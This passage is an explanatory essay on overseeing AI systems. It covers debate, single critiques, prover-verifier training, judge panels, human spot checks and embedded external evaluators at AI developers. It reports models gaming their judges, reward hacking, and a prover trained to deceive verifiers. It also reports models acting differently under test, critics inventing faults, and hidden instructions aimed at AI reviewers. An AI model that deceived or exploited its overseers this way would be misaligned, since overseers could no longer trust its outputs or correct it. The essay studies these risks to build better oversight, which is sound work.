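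Irving and colleagues supported debate with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited time can settle only questions in a class called NP alone, where a correct answer has a proof short enough to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which most researchers believe is a much larger class. It includes questions such as who would win certain complicated board games. If each debater plays its best moves, the judge has to follow only one game instead of every possible game. In practice, debaters are imperfect and judges can misread even a short argument.

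Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image. When debaters chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. These debaters could select pixels but not falsify them, whereas a debater who writes sentences can also make false claims.

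Early experiments with text gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reviews work in which debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve people's answers to reading-comprehension questions. Longer debates did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate also helped weaker AI judges under those conditions. When Kenton and colleagues let the judge see everything the debaters saw, debate no longer consistently beat having the judge answer without one.

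Peer review is closer to Kenton and colleagues' set-up, because the reviewer has the whole paper. The author knows things the reviewer doesn't, such as which experiments failed, but an AI opponent reading the same paper wouldn't know them either.

### Debates in front of people and AI judges

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

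People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In a comparison called consultancy, other people questioned a single model that argued for one of the statements. Their accuracy went from 51 to 49 percent, about what guessing would give. Consultancy resembles an ordinary submission, in which only the author makes a case.

The benefit of debate is less certain than these figures suggest. The debate group started well below 50 percent, so even random second answers would probably have raised its accuracy. The five experiments with people had 507 participants in total, and if about 100 took part in each, the gap between 57.6 percent after debate and 49 percent after consultancy could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise there, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was not statistically significant.

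Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so the test is weak evidence of how they would judge work beyond their own knowledge.

Weak judges may do better with a less combative format than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. The weakest judge did 6.3 percent better on average with this format than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse. These figures come from a single pair of advisers. Advisers who cooperate might also agree on a mistake, and a weak judge would then see no dispute to alert it to the error.

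### What an opponent could expose

An opponent that read a paper's extracted text could warn the judge about a hidden instruction. But if the judge received the same text, it might obey the instruction anyway, so it would be simpler to remove hidden text before the debate began. Self-praise seems easy to rebut, because the opponent can point out that a phrase like "trusted by every client" comes with no evidence.

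Favourable rewriting is harder to expose. If an author exaggerates a paper's novelty, the opponent can name an earlier paper that did the same thing. But if every statement is true and only the emphasis has changed, the opponent has no error to point out and can only argue for a different emphasis. The judge then has to decide between two slanted accounts.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. The study examined whether deliberate rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage with human judges. An opponent rewarded for winning also has a reason to use such strategies, even when it is defending the truth.

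Carro and colleagues cite two experiments that trained models through debate. Wells and colleagues (2026) used a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that models trained through debate did less reward hacking (raising their score without doing the task properly) than models trained in the ordinary way on an AI judge's scores. Debate may therefore slow overoptimisation without preventing it.

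### A single critique

Much of the benefit of debate may come from one good objection. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a model answered programming and logic problems. A critic then assessed each answer and argued for or against it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only what the answering model wrote.

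The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1. This score averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge can't score high by approving everything. The figures in brackets are the shares of problems each model solved alone.

| Task | Answering model and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
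| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

In the three pairings with large gains, the share of incorrect answers that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the critic caused few extra rejections of correct answers. Elasky and colleagues consider wrong approvals more harmful in training than wrong rejections, because a wrong approval teaches a model that flawed work earns a reward, while a wrong rejection only withholds a reward from good work.

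A large gap in problem-solving ability between critic and judge did not guarantee a gain. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize, from only five pairings, that the critic must also be better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and that the judge must check the critic's objection instead of merely noting it. In the two pairings with little or no gain, the critic and judge were about equally good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judges checked answers much less often once a critic had spoken. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one critique gave most of the benefit with fewer steps.

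Elasky and colleagues cite experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) in which AI critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critics sometimes invented problems, so a person who trusted them could reject good work.

Better critics may not be enough as models improve. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. Engels and colleagues (2025) tested oversight in four games and found that it failed more often as the overseen system grew stronger, although it failed least often in debate.

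A critic would probably be more useful against invented results than against a change of tone. If a program is faulty, the critic can supply an input that anyone can test to see the program fail. With a paper, the critic may only be able to say that the authors overstate their contribution, and a judge who can't verify that objection may ignore it or accept it too readily. The critic also reads text that the submitter controls, so a hidden instruction could target the critic instead of the judge.

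### Training a verifier against a deceiver

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a model that solves grade-school math problems, the prover, together with a smaller model that judges its solutions, the verifier. The prover plays one of two roles. The helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, while the sneaky prover earns one for wrong solutions that do.

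The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct by training on solutions from both provers, along with the right answers. Suppose the sneaky prover learns to add a confident last line that makes the verifier miss a subtraction mistake. In the next round, the verifier trains on many wrong solutions with confident last lines, so it learns to give less weight to the last line and more to the subtraction. The sneaky prover then needs a new trick, while the helpful prover learns to write steps that a small model can follow.

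During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's, so the same procedure also produces a model that is better at deceiving people.

The method is meant to keep solutions easy to check. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to follow. They describe a trade-off between a model's performance and how easily people can check its work, so a developer might have to accept somewhat fewer correct answers to get ones that people can verify.

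A conference could train an AI reviewer in a similar way. The sneaky author would take papers with known errors and add hidden instructions, self-praise or confident rewriting, and the reviewer would learn that these don't indicate whether the paper is sound. This would probably work well against hidden instructions and stock phrases of praise, but it would protect less against tricks the sneaky author never discovered.

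Favourable rewriting would again be the hardest to counter, because the reviewer needs correct labels to learn from. Unlike a mathematics problem, which has a known answer, a paper has no agreed score for its importance. Planting errors in papers would supply some labels, but a reviewer trained on them might get better at finding errors and still overrate a paper that exaggerates its novelty. Kirchner and colleagues hope that later methods will need few labels or none.

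### Several judges, or one kept in reserve

Text tuned to one judge may not persuade another. If three judges each wrongly approve a flawed answer 20 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will approve it only 0.8 percent of the time. If they make the same mistakes because they share a weakness, the figure stays at 20 percent. Correlated errors limited the value of extra reviewers for the same reason.

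Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven AI judges, but none of the methods they used to combine the verdicts significantly improved accuracy. But when the researchers combined human judges' verdicts in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it.

Discussion could make a panel of similar AI judges worse. Judges in the minority who started out correct changed their minds more often than those who started out mistaken. The pattern reversed when the panel contained different models. A developer who wants several opinions should therefore choose different models, and preferably record each verdict before the judges confer.

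Developers can also keep one judge out of training, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their panel of three models. The model being trained never receives that judge's feedback, so it can't learn the judge's weaknesses directly. But this protection weakens if the developer keeps using the held-out judge's scores to make decisions. Releasing whichever saved version of a model this judge scores highest is a kind of best-of-n sampling. After many such choices, the developer has in effect tuned the model to the held-out judge as well.

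A second judge is most useful against hidden instructions if it reads page images while the first reads extracted text. It may also help against self-praise, since adding a flattering sentence moved résumés up DeepSeek's rankings but had little effect on GPT-4o-mini's. It would help against rewriting only if the two judges rewarded different things, and AI reviewers' preferences seem to overlap a lot.

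### Human spot checks

People can check a random sample of an AI judge's verdicts. If experts examine 400 randomly chosen approved answers and find that 40 are bad, the true share of bad answers among all those approved is probably between 7 and 13 percent. This holds whether the judge approved ten thousand answers or ten million, so a fairly small sample can be enough.

A developer should sample and check the highest-scoring answers separately, because best-of-n sampling and training both favour them and the judge's mistakes tend to be concentrated there. The developer also has to repeat the check during training, because the model may come to exploit new weaknesses in the judge as it changes.

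A small sample is unlikely to reveal rare faults. If experts check 300 answers and find nothing wrong, up to about 1 percent of all the answers could still be bad. A dangerous fault that occurs in one answer in 10,000 would be absent from a sample of that size 97 percent of the time.

Larger samples don't help when the experts are fooled too. If 10 percent of approved answers are bad but experts notice only 60 percent of the bad ones, they will estimate that about 6 percent are bad. Checking 10,000 answers instead of 400 would bring the estimate within about half a point of 6 percent, and the developer would be more confident in the wrong number. Planted errors can reveal how much experts miss, but only for the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

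Spot checks by human experts should work well against hidden instructions, because a person who reads the visible page won't see them and may give a very different verdict from the AI's. Spot checks should also help against self-praise, which experienced readers tend to discount. Rewriting a paper to sound more confident is harder to catch, because confident claims may impress people too. If an exaggerated abstract raised the AI's score by one point and the experts' by half a point, comparing the scores would reveal only half of the inflation in the AI's score.

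### Judging a developer by its own report

AI developers also write documents about the safety of their systems, and outsiders have to decide whether to believe them. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports with access to some of the evidence behind them.

In its February report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) found the argument inadequate. The argument relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to support the conclusion, and in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

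*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a subtler problem with the August report. In the public version, Anthropic described a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

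METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, so a fact-checker would have found nothing to correct. But "not yet by a factor of 2" and "about 2, possibly more" give readers quite different impressions, as did the rewritten papers that described the same results with more or less emphasis. METR could see the difference only because it had the private version.

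An AI regulator that had a model summarise such reports, as FDA staff can do with drug companies' documents, would face the same difficulty. The developer could test its wording on a similar model, and the summary could be no more informative than the version the regulator received. Defences against hidden text wouldn't help, because the missing information wouldn't be in the file.

### Evaluators inside the companies

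Direct inspection lets evaluators look at the systems and records behind a report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late. It cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack arose much earlier in development. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

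In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team access like that of its own employees. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices and have access similar to that of the company's risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions in categories defined in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

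OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes narrower assignments for four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

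The fourth, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Training records are valuable for this because they can show which behaviour earned a reward. A company's summary might leave that out, and the model's own answers might not reveal it.

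Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove each of a developer's safety claims. This gives evaluators a clear task, but a developer that chooses the claims could leave out the ones it can't support. Apollo also warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.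 In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### Limits on what evaluators can publish

Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include its most capable ones. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, will receive Transluce's full report, including the results Transluce can't publish.

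METR's work at Anthropic shows how much redaction can remove. In the spring report on four companies, METR said that, apart from exceptions it noted, redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. By November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

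METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which important evidence was missing, which is much better than a company's unchecked assurance. But METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts can't examine it to decide which is right.

An evaluator with good access has little reason to worry about hidden instructions or self-praise in a company's report, because the evaluator can look at the records instead. The company could still select evaluators or records in its own favour. For example, OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff and decides whether to grant their requests for more access, though Transluce will publicly report which requests OpenAI declined.

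The records can also be too long for people to read. Transluce, for example, will have access to many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. If evaluators use AI to search such transcripts, they will again depend on a model's reading of text that other models wrote, sometimes for a grader. They could check that reading by going through a random sample in full, including transcripts in which the AI found nothing wrong.
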